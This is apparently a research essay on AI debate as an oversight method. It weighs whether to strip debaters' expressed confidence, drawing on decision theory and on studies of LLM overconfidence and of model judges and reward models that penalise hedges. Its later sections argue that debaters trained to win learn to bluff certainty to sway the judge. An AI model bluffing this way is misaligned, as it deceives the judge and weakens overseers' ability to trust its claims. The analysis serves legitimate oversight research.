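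An underreacting judge may still benefit from seeing fewer grades of confidence. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, a person starts at 50% and can take a gamble that wins 20 or loses 30. Evidence will move the correct probability of winning to 0, 5/8 or 7/8, each equally likely. The gamble is worth taking when that probability is above 3/5, but this person moves only halfway towards the correct figure and so turns down the gamble at 5/8. The expected payoff is about 4.6. Merging the two higher grades into a single grade of 3/4 raises it to 5, because the person now takes the gamble in both cases. Without any evidence, the person turns down the gamble and the payoff is 0. A rewriter could therefore help an underreacting judge by replacing many grades of confidence with two or three, but not by removing them all.

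Ahmed and Salow raise the problem that a reasoner may not know exactly what evidence it has received. In their example, someone glances at an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions, and can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer knows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Asked to bet on odd or even, the observer chooses even, because two of the three numbers are even, and loses. The same reasoning loses the bet wherever the hand is. Judges also read words such as "probably" imprecisely, but neighbouring grades of confidence usually point towards the same verdict, whereas neighbouring numbers are never both odd or both even. The problem therefore gives little support to flattening.

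### If the debaters respond

The theorems may also not apply if debaters would write different text when the judge can see their confidence. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee behind Good's theorem can fail in games, where the decision maker's actions may affect how likely different states of the world are. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives a case in which a reliable predictor fills two boxes before someone chooses between them. The chooser can look out of a window first for free, but the predictor leaves $2 if she expects the chooser not to look and only $1 if she expects the chooser to look. Debaters in training could similarly adapt to a judge who reads confidence.

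More bluffing does not by itself justify flattening. If nothing else changes, an ideal judge gives the debaters' confidence less weight, and accuracy falls no lower than the 70% that flattening would give. Flattening might make the debaters honest again, since they would gain nothing by bluffing, but the rewriter would delete their honest confidence before the judge could use it.

Whitmeyer (2019), in *Bayesian Elicitation*, illustrates this with an executive who has to decide whether to close a branch of a firm. The chance that the branch is viable is two-thirds. Its manager knows whether it is, and must decide whether to invest in it. The manager gains 1 point for investing if and only if the branch is viable, and 2 points if the branch stays open. The executive's results depend on how much they can see:

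- If they see the investment decision, managers of viable and failing branches make the same choice. The executive learns nothing and is right two-thirds of the time.
- If an intermediary always reports that everything is fine, managers make the right investment because it can no longer give them away. The executive still learns nothing and is still right two-thirds of the time.
- If the intermediary always reports "fine" when the manager invests, but reports "bad" half the time when the manager does not, the executive is right five-sixths of the time. The manager of a failing branch now has nothing to gain by investing, since either choice is worth 2 points on average.

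Partial blurring can therefore work better than either full disclosure or complete removal. Whitmeyer also cites experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim in which people became more truthful when an intermediary randomly obscured their answers. In one experiment the lost information could outweigh the extra honesty, but in another the receiver benefited overall.

This is harder to make work in a debate. The manager of a failing branch gives up a point by investing, but a debater gives up nothing by writing "certainly". If a debater cares only about having its claim accepted, it will choose the wording most likely to achieve that, whether or not the claim is true, and random blurring does not change this. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for rivals who lose nothing by sending each other messages, and shows that even a small loss can make the messages partly informative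 if it differs between senders. Blurring a debater's confidence would therefore need to be combined with some penalty for bluffing, such as a real risk that the opponent will expose the bluff.

The best remaining argument for flattening is that it might improve the text it leaves, because debaters that cannot win by sounding sure may spend more words on evidence. In the example where half the debaters bluff, flattening would be worthwhile for an ideal judge if better arguments raised the judge's accuracy from 70% to above 73.5%. If every debater bluffed, any improvement would be enough.

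Conversely, a debater whose case rests on several tests that are each 70% reliable may leave them out if it expects the rewriter to present each one as conclusive.

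## Whether a debater's confidence tracks the truth

The honest debater in the earlier example marked 80% of its true claims "sure" but only 30% of its false ones. Researchers often measure how well confidence separates true claims from false ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives more confidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The debater in the example scores 0.75, and real debaters may do worse.

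If the debater did only a little worse, its confidence would stop changing verdicts. A debater that scored 0.6 and still marked 80% of its true claims "sure" would also mark 60% of its false ones "sure". If 70% of its claims were true, most of its "unsure" claims would be true as well (14 of every 26), so the judge should accept every claim. The judge could use the marks only to choose which claims to check first.

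### Confidence in winning

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models hold 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave three speeches and, after each one, privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. It placed the first bet before seeing its opponent's case. The average bet was 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. Since exactly one side wins each debate, calibrated bets would average 50%.

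In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were 75% or more, which Prasad and Nguyen call mathematically impossible. Two calibrated debaters could both bet this high in a single debate, because neither side had seen the other's final speech when it placed its last bet, and debaters with different information can both be optimistic. But calibrated debaters could not do so this often. They win at least three-quarters of the time when they bet 75% or more. Since 100 debates produce only 100 wins, they could place at most 133 such bets, of which at most 33 could lose. One bet loses whenever both sides bet 75% or more, so this could happen in at most 33 debates out of 100.

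The models grew more confident even when they had no reason to assume a weaker opponent. When each one debated a copy of itself, and the prompt described the opponent as equally capable, the average bet rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt gave the chance of winning as exactly 50%, bets rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. The most effective way to limit the rise was to ask the models to consider why the opponent might win, which held it to about three points.

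The models' opening bets also varied little from one debate to the next, so a judge cannot learn much from them. Their standard deviation was 8 points. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters, who put their chance of winning at 65% on average, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

However, a bet on winning is different from confidence in a claim. A debater can be sure that its answer is right but expect to lose because it thinks the judge will not follow the proof, or it can expect to win with a claim that it considers false. Policy motions have no answer key, so the experiment could not compare the bets with the truth. It also could not establish whether the more confident side won more often, because the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes reversed their own verdicts when they saw the same debate again. The study shows that debaters are overconfident about winning,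 but it leaves open whether more confident debaters are more likely to be right or to win.

It also offers a little evidence about bluffing. When both debaters could see the bets, the average opening bet was 63.5%, almost the same as when the bets were private, although in some cases a model wrote in its private reasoning that it was betting strategically. But these models had not been trained to win debates, and they gained nothing if a bluff worked.

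### Which kinds of overconfidence a judge can correct

As noted earlier, a judge who knows a debater's record can correct for its overconfidence, but adjusting the numbers cannot repair poor discrimination.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, give an example of confidence that was far too high but still useful. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, state its chance for each, and then try to settle them. Its forecasts averaged 61.7% on the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, but it settled nine of them (10.3%).

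| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts were badly wrong as probabilities, but their AUROC was 0.714, not far below the invented debater's. A mathematician who had seen this table could read "80%" as a little over a third. They could also save effort by starting with the 17 conjectures that the model rated at 75% or more, since it settled four of those and only five of the other 70. The exact figures could easily change, because there were only nine successes and several relied on a shared argument. The model was also forecasting whether it would find a proof, which is different from judging whether a finished claim is true.

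Correcting excess confidence does not always take much data. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate whether other models' answers were right, then tested it on a new set of questions. Its estimates were off by about 10.5 percentage points on average. After an adjustment based on 5% of the new data, the error fell to 3.1 points. The AUROC stayed at 0.896 because the adjustment changed the estimates but hardly affected how the answers ranked.

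A debater's overconfidence may not be so regular. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Each answer appeared once as the model's own and once as the user's. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, at 8 to 22 points.

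The models had not chosen these answers. The researchers presented each of the four options for every question as the model's own, so the label alone made the difference. Only one option could be right, but a model's confidence in the four added up to between 198% and 315% on average. A debater defending an answer assigned by the rules is in much the same position.

Subtracting a fixed amount would not undo this effect, because its size ranged from under 2 points to 46, depending on the model and the way of asking. It was especially large for some wrong answers, which received almost no confidence when attributed to the user but up to 60% when attributed to the model. The label can therefore make wrong answers harder to tell from right ones, as well as raising confidence in both. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend asking a model about its answer as if the user had given it. In a debate,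 this would mean asking for the debater's confidence separately from the speeches defending its answer.

### How well recent models discriminate

The newest models differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Subtracting 16 points would correct the average, but the model put almost every answer at 90% or above, so the judge would still see nearly the same number for every claim. On the buried-evidence version of the test, it went below 90% on only five of 123 answers, and four of those five were wrong. Five answers are too few to settle the point, but they fit the earlier argument that a hedge can still be informative when high confidence no longer is. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. It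 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident on the buried-evidence version.

On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test, larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. It was clearly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, though it was underconfident on all four types of question. A judge who discounted every debater's confidence by the same amount would therefore make this model's reported confidence less accurate. Developers can also train models to report calibrated confidence, which may make any correction unnecessary.

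The models in these tests answered questions alone, and their confidence may track the truth less well when they discuss questions with other models. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 discuss whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One played a sceptic, one an advocate and one an expert in the field. They were cooperating, so none gained by bluffing. Even so, the AUROC of their confidence was only 0.535 before they read one another's arguments and 0.606 afterwards. Verdicts given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for verdicts given with 60% to 70% confidence.

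Here, adjusting the confidence numbers would help the judge only a little. The adjustment would have to treat verdicts given with the highest confidence as slightly less likely to be correct than those given with moderate confidence, and it would still separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones only weakly. The task may explain some of the gap between Ji's results and the others, because a model judging whether a text supports a claim cannot draw on a record of what it has remembered correctly. But debaters often argue over this kind of question. Assigning debaters a side may also make their confidence less reliable, since an advocate looks for support whether or not there is any.

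### Whether the wording carries the confidence

A judge who reads only the debate depends on the debater's wording, which may not reflect even the confidence the debater would report if asked. Across 3,000 of the arguments in the study by Ji, an automatic measure of hedging had almost no correlation with whether the agent was right (−0.03) or with the numerical confidence the agent reported (−0.01). Deleting those hedges would have removed very little information useful to the judge. However, the measure may have missed differences between kinds of hedge. A hedge like "I could not check the second table" could be informative even if the average "perhaps" is not.

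Other researchers compare wording with a model's internal confidence, which they estimate by asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answers conflict. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" as an example. It makes two assertions, the second less decisively. For a response with *N* assertions, the score is

F = 1 − (1/*N*) · Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

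Suppose readers rate the decisiveness of the first assertion at 1 and the second at 0.5. If the model always calls Obama an American politician when asked again, and nine of its ten repeated answers agree on 1961, the gaps between decisiveness and consistency are 0 and 0.4. The score is 1 minus the average gap, or 0.8. It is below 1 because the model hedged the second assertion more than its repeated answers justified.

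To compare models, researchers average this score evenly across all levels of internal confidence. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, which *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes as only weak alignment. For comparison, a model that stated everything with complete certainty would score 0.5, and one that hedged every claim to the same moderate degree would score 0.75. A rewriter that applied this uniform hedging could therefore improve a typical model's score while removing every difference in expressed confidence between its claims. The score measures how close the wording comes to internal confidence, but a judge also needs the wording to vary with that confidence.

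Even if a debater's wording perfectly matched its internal confidence, its confident claims could still be false. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* distinguishes matching internal confidence from matching the facts. A model that gives the same false answer every time has high internal confidence, and wording that accurately reflects that confidence will mislead the judge.

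Confidence can also be estimated from token probabilities, the probabilities a model gives to each fragment of text as it writes, instead of from its wording. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) studied these probabilities in debates where one copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of marks for a student essay and another challenged its reasoning. A separate model graded the arguments and flagged serious failures such as invented evidence. Token probabilities distinguished flagged arguments from the rest with an AUROC of 0.804 for the first debater, but only 0.634 for the challenger.

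The experiment compared one model's token probabilities with another model's opinion of the reasoning. Despite the paper's title, it did not test whether the debaters were lying or whether their claims were true. Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest correlations they found with the individual grades, so a new set of debates would probably give weaker ones. If the difference between the roles holds up, it matters for debate because debaters spend much of their time attacking the other side's case, where their confidence may be least informative.

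These probabilities don't appear in the transcript the judge reads, so a rewriter cannot remove them. They would be useful as a separate signal that the people running the debate could collect themselves.

### Whether confidence adds anything to the text

A debater's stated confidence is hardest to replace if it carries information about the debater's reliability that no outside reader, including another model, could work out from the arguments.

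Xiao and colleagues found little sign that a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. They trained each of two models of about 70 billion parameters, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether it and the other would answer exam questions correctly. When the models saw only the questions, neither had an advantage in predicting its own success. When they also saw the answers, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen being better at answering the questions itself.

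A debater's confidence can still help the judge even if it contains no private knowledge. In AI debate the judge is usually weaker than the debaters, so it may not be able to make the estimate that an outsider as capable as the debaters could. The opponent could provide that estimate, but it is also trying to win.

Xiao and colleagues also found that predictions were substantially more accurate when the predictor saw the whole response rather than just the chosen option. Part of the gain may come from phrases such as "I believe the answer is", and part from the explanation around the answer, which a good rewriter would keep. The comparison removed both at once, so it does not show how much the expressed confidence alone contributed.

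The results are somewhat different on questions where capable models disagree, which are the ones debates concentrate on. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that two models are usually right or wrong together, so one model's success helps predict the other's. They therefore looked at questions that exactly one of two models had answered correctly. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, recorded before the models answered. On factual questions, a model's own states predicted its success slightly better than another model's states did, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside prediction and a perfect one. On mathematics, a model's own states gave no advantage.

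Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a model's memory for facts is partly specific to that model, while anyone who reads a mathematical problem can see how difficult it is. If so, a debater's confidence is more worth keeping when it says it remembers a date than when it says a proof is sound. But predictions were much less accurate on these disputed questions than in general. The reported gaps imply an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 in most of the factual tests, even with access to the model's internal states, so a judge who sees only the debater's words should probably expect less. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at predicting whether they are right.

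There is stronger evidence that models have information about how they will behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's explanation of its own answer with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. But a debater may be able to predict what it would say about a load figure without being able to judge whether the figure is right.

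### Whether sincerity shows

If debaters argue differently when they believe their case, the text may reveal their confidence even after a rewriter has removed every explicit sign of it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They asked four models for their view of each question five times, and discarded questions on which any model's view changed with the wording. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

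All four models were more persuasive on the side they believed. This could be because insincere debaters are at a disadvantage, which would be encouraging for debate, or because the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. Models often share moral views, and the judge tended to favour the same side of a question whoever argued for it, with 84.5% agreement across repeated debates in which both sides spoke at once.

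A second comparison points the other way. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments written by the same model, one for the side that model believed and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's own belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the other side. A judge who took clarity and vigour as signs of sincerity would therefore tend to pick the argument the model didn't believe.

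When the models could choose a side and knew that the judge leaned against their own view, they also often chose the judge's side. A debater's choice of answer may therefore reveal more about what it thinks the judge believes than about what it believes itself. These results can't show whether the debaters were right, because the questions had no agreed answers, but they give little reason to expect a judge to be able to infer a debater's real confidence from the quality of its arguments.

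### When to record confidence

How well an eyewitness's confidence tracks accuracy depends heavily on when it is recorded. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed research on witnesses who pick a suspect from a police lineup. They argue that confidence is highly informative if the police run the first lineup properly. This means that the lineup contains only one suspect, who does not stand out, and that the officer in charge does not know which person is the suspect. The officer also warns the witness that the culprit may not be there, and records the witness's confidence immediately. Under these conditions, a witness who is very sure is usually right, and an unsure witness is much more likely to be wrong.

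Confidence at trial is a much poorer guide to accuracy. By then the witness may have learned that the police suspected the same person, seen the face again and told the story many times. These experiences can make a mistaken witness as certain as a correct one, without giving either any new information about the crime. DNA evidence has cleared some people convicted on the testimony of witnesses who were hesitant at first but certain at trial.

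Asking debaters for their confidence early does not necessarily make it more reliable. The models in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment were already far too confident before they saw any opposing argument, and Ji found that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better after the agents had read one another's reasoning. A good rebuttal is evidence, so a debater, unlike a witness waiting for trial, can learn something relevant in the meantime.

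Even the first bets in Prasad and Nguyen's debates came after each model had a side and had written a speech for it. A closer equivalent of the first lineup would be to ask each model how likely each answer is before it knows which one it will defend. The question should not hint at a preferred answer, and the probabilities the model gives should not affect its reward. Carro and colleagues measured their debaters' views beforehand, but on questions where nobody could check whether the more strongly held views were right. On questions with known answers, the same procedure would show how much of a debater's confidence predates its role as an advocate, and whether that part is more accurate than the rest.

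## How judges read confidence, and who gains when it is removed

Confidence that tracks the truth helps only if the judge interprets it correctly. This matters more for an honest, well-calibrated debater than for a bluffer, because the honest debater hedges when it has doubts, and a judge who treats hedges as weakness will side with its opponent. Removing expressed confidence would protect the honest debater from such a judge, but it would take away an advantage when the judge knows how reliable the debater's confidence is.

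### How people respond to confidence

People tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge (Price and Stone, 2004). This can reverse when the speaker is caught in an error. In a mock-jury study by Tenney and colleagues (2007), a confident witness lost more credibility after being caught in an error than a cautious witness did.

That correction works only if the judge learns who was wrong. In an AI debate the judge may never find out unless the opponent exposes the error and the judge can follow the explanation.

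Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found signs of both effects. They gave people a quiz with two possible answers to each question, while a persuader tried to steer them by chat towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer the human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

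Claude used fewer hedges than the human persuaders and more extreme words, such as "completely" and "totally". Quiz takers agreed more often with persuaders who used more extreme words. The number of hedges made no measurable difference, so there is no sign that people punished hedging. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3 gave the same two results. These results are weak evidence that the extreme words themselves persuaded people, because the counts ignored context and persuaders who use such words may also have other persuasive habits.

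Some quiz takers caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer, meaning they stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. Afterwards, their agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Among people who caught DeepSeek, agreement fell from 67.0% to 57.4%, but it barely changed among people who caught a human persuader. Over the course of the quiz, agreement with Claude declined when it argued for wrong answers and did not clearly decline when it argued for right ones, so the distrust was fairly selective. But people could catch Claude only because they already knew the answer to at least one question, so a judge who knows none of the answers could not catch it this way.

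The detective debates of Liu and colleagues are closer to AI debate. Verdicts in those debates shifted by 8.6 points because of anchoring, fallacies, jargon and length, not confidence. This shows that presentation can sway people even when an opponent responds, but not that a confident tone would.

In the experiment, the 88 participants who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They may have noticed the manipulation and discounted it. But the question about bias came after the verdict, so they may instead have rejected that side for other reasons and then called it biased. Speaking order, which a rewriter cannot change, mattered more than any of the manipulations. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

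### How model judges respond

The evidence that model judges mark down hedged answers is much stronger. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a test in which five models marked answers as correct or incorrect. Some answers included a hedge such as "I'm not sure", some a booster such as "very confidently", and some neither. On one set of correct answers, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the plain versions, 91.2% of the boosted ones and 73.7% of the hedged ones. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of the plain versions but only 47.8% of the hedged ones. GPT-4-turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more of the hedged answers than of the plain ones.

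The judges in this test had a reference answer, so they didn't need the writer's confidence. Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", come close to declining the question, which may explain part of the drop. But people doing the same task were right about 87% of the time whichever version they saw. This shows that people can ignore hedges when they have the answer, but it is weak evidence of what they would do without it.

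Those models date from 2024. The closest thing to a repeat on recent models is *Style over Substance?*, in which Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference papers in a confident version and a cautious one. Six models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed each version separately. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference. For 21.0% of the papers it accepted only the confident version, and for 2.8% only the cautious one. Its scores also agreed with human reviewers' scores more closely than any other model's did, so a judge can be good at the task overall and still be easily swayed by tone.

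Hedges seem to account for most of the difference in scores. Adding them to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models in this further test, while adding boosters to the cautious versions did not reliably raise them. However, the experiment used much more hedging than boosting. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, up from 1.5 in the originals, while the confident versions had 3.2 boosters, up from 1.9. A debater who hedged only its doubtful claims might see its score fall much less.

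The same bias appears in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and gave them to five reward models. When the correct answer included the hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it, even though hedging is most clearly honest when the answer is wrong.

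There is less evidence that sounding more confident persuades model judges. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that models debating each other changed their answers more often when their opponent stated higher confidence. But the more confident opponents may also have had better arguments, and the experiment could not separate the effect of confidence from that of argument quality.

If this pattern holds in debate, the best way to bluff a model judge is to leave out hedges, without needing to add words like "certainly". Flattening would barely change a bluffer's text, which already consists of bare assertions. It would mostly change the honest debater's text, and would help that debater with these judges.

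### Who gains

One part of the 2024 test resembles a debate, because the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. GPT-4o did so 93.3% of the time when both answers were unhedged, but only 88.3% when the correct answer alone was hedged. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%. Removing the hedge would therefore raise the win rate of an honest debater who is right but admits some doubt against a blunt opponent, by 5 percentage points with GPT-4o and about 30 with Llama-3-8B. Hedging both answers had almost no effect on GPT-4o (93.1%), so the harm comes from one side hedging more than the other.

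Flattening expressed confidence would also help the honest debater when it is wrong, but it would make the judge less accurate. GPT-4o picked the correct answer 96.2% of the time when only the wrong answer was hedged. Removing that hedge would raise the wrong answer's win rate from 3.8% to 6.7%.

An invented example shows how far their interests can diverge. An honest debater and a bluffer defend opposite answers, each is right half the time, and the arguments give the judge nothing to go on. The honest debater says "sure" 80% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, like the one in the earlier example. The bluffer always says "sure". The results for three kinds of judge are:

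| Judge | Honest debater wins when right | Honest debater wins when wrong | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both debaters' records | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Sides with whoever sounds surer | 40% | 15% | 62.5% |
| Reads flattened text | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first judge ignores the bluffer's "sure" and follows the honest debater's marks. The second picks at random when both debaters sound sure and otherwise sides with the bluffer. With this second judge, flattening the text would raise the honest debater's win rate from 40% to 50% in debates where it is right, but it would also make the judge less accurate. Punishing hedges is unfair to the honest debater, but its hedges do mean that it is probably wrong (seven times out of nine here), and flattening discards that information.

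Flattening expressed confidence also helps the judge if the arguments are good enough. If the arguments alone would lead the judge to the right answer more than seven times out of nine, but it lets a hedge override them, it would do better not to see the hedge.

Most of the model judges tested so far punish hedges and have no way of checking them, so flattening does not hurt an honest debater who faces one. If the judge knows the debaters' records, though, flattening removes an advantage the honest debater had. In the example, the honest debater's win rate when it is right falls from 80% to 50%, the same as the bluffer's.

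Such records are hard to get. A model judge usually has no memory of earlier debates, so somebody would have to measure the debaters' past accuracy and put it in the prompt. The two debaters are also often copies of one model, as they were when Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges, so they share a record. The judge can use that record to learn how often the model is right when it says "sure", but not to decide which debater is more trustworthy.

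Even when the judge has no track record to consult, removing expressed confidence can hurt an honest debater whose opponent is good at finding errors. Once the rewriter has removed "probably", the debater will lose as much credibility as a confident witness would for an error it had warned about. A bluffer loses that credibility with or without the rewriter, because it sounded confident to begin with.

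Without expressed confidence, the honest debater still keeps any advantage its arguments give it, but the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues does not settle whether sincerity gives it such an advantage.

### Whether people and models need different treatment

In the 2026 comparison by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people more reliably than it helped weaker models, but the models also differed from one another. When the instructions gave Claude Sonnet 4 a mistaken general view of the topic, its accuracy on specific questions fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. With the same kind of instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

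People do not always judge debates more accurately than models. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people and models judge debates about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Model judges reached 69.8% after the debates, and 78.5% when their instructions included the background and beliefs of a particular kind of person. The two studies show that a debate format that works for one judge may fail with another, but neither varied how confident the debaters sounded, so they don't show which judges would benefit from removing expressed confidence.

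The case for treating human and model judges differently rests on studies of wording, which suggest opposite effects on the two. Among people, extreme boosters were associated with greater persuasion, while hedges did not seem to make speakers less persuasive. This supports the earlier idea of removing boosters and keeping hedges for human judges. The same rule would do little for most model judges, because they give lower scores to hedged arguments and the rule would keep the hedges. It might even make matters worse if boosters were lowering the bluffer's score by a few points, because removing them would raise it.

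When the judge is a model, researchers can also change the judge instead of the text. Fein and colleagues compared the internal activity of five reward models on hedged and direct versions of the same answers. For each model, they averaged the difference and removed that component whenever the model scored an answer. All five then penalised hedges less. They still preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, but preferred hedged answers where they had ranked them incorrectly. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

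This remedy can go too far, just as flattening can. In a second test, Fein and colleagues labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence, and measured how well the reward models' preference for higher labels correlated with getting the question right. Removing the models' response to the labels raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, which had apparently been using the labels sensibly. A weaker version of the correction did not harm the second model.

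A judge can also record its assessment of the evidence before it considers anything else. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that confident wording could shift model judges' verdicts even between identical summaries of a document. They then had the judges write notes on each summary, citing passages from the source, and did not let them change the notes before scoring. This made the judges markedly less sensitive to irrelevant cues such as labels. A debate judge could take notes on the evidence and rebuttals in the same way, and consider the debaters' confidence only where the notes did not settle the question. But if a debater's confidence rests on experience it cannot explain, the judge will have no passage to cite.

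### A break-even rule

Whether to show confidence to a particular judge depends on how often the confidence is calibrated and how badly bluffing misleads that judge. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy when the confidence it sees is calibrated, *c* its accuracy when the confidence is bluffed, and *f* its accuracy on flattened text. If a share *p* of debates have calibrated confidence, a judge who sees the confidence is right with probability *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. As long as *a* is greater than *c*, this beats *f* when

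*p* > (*f* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

In the earlier example, *a* = 0.77 and *f* = 0.70. If we assume that *c* = 0.45, so that the judge does slightly worse than a coin toss when debaters bluff, the break-even share is 0.25/0.32, or 78%. It is this high because a bluffed debate lowers the judge's accuracy by 25 points, while a calibrated one raises it by only 7.

The result depends heavily on *c*. If bluffing lowered accuracy only to 0.60, the break-even share would be 59%. For an ideal judge like the one in the earlier example, *c* would equal *f*, and showing confidence would improve accuracy even if only a few debates were calibrated. Teaching a judge to discount bluffs may therefore help as much as making the debaters more honest.

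The pairs in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* make it possible to estimate the share for real judges. Here *a* is the judge's accuracy when the right answer carries a booster and the wrong one a hedge, *c* is its accuracy when these are the other way round, and *f* is its accuracy when both are plain:

| Judge | *a* | *f* | *c* | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.4% | 77.3% | 63.4% | 56% |
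| Llama-3-8B | 89.4% | 77.0% | 52.2% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 93.3% | 90.3% | 67% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.5% | 88.5% | 75.8% | 72% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.1% | 92.9% | 88.8% | 95% |

All five judges lost more accuracy from misplaced confidence than they gained from well-placed confidence, so each break-even share is above one half. The shares for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo are rough, because the wording changed their accuracy by only a few points either way. A wrong decision about flattening would not reduce these two judges' accuracy much, but it would substantially reduce that of the two Llama models.

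In this table, *p* is the share of debates in which the right side is the one that sounds sure, among those where only one side does. This is close to what AUROC measures, so the figures from the previous section can be roughly compared with the standard. The invented honest debater, at 0.75, would meet it for every judge except GPT-4-turbo. The cooperating agents that Ji studied reached 0.606 at best, which would meet it only for GPT-3.5-turbo. The comparison is rough because AUROC compares claims drawn at random, whereas two debaters argue about the same question and each has a side to defend.

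Anyone planning to use debate could measure all four quantities for their own judge and debaters on questions with known answers. But they would have to keep measuring *p* during training, because it may fall as the debaters learn what wins.

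## Why training to win encourages bluffing

Economists call communication cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the receiver cannot check it. A debater's expressed confidence is often cheap talk. Economists have used models to work out when a receiver can still learn something from such messages.

### The argument from costless messages

The case against trusting a trained debater's confidence has four premises:

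1. A debater wants the judge to side with it, whether or not it is right.
2. Sounding sure costs the debater nothing.
3. The judge sides a little more often with a debater that sounds sure.
4. Training makes a debater more likely to write whatever has won before.

In the earlier example with honest debaters, the judge accepted only claims marked "sure", so a debater with a doubtful claim could win only by writing "sure". If all four premises hold, every debater learns in training to mark doubtful claims "sure", and the judge then learns nothing from the mark.

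An adviser whose interests conflict only partly with the listener's need not go this far. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows some quantity and wants the listener to act as if it were higher or lower than it is. The paper shows that the adviser divides the range of possible values into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true one. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative these reports can be.

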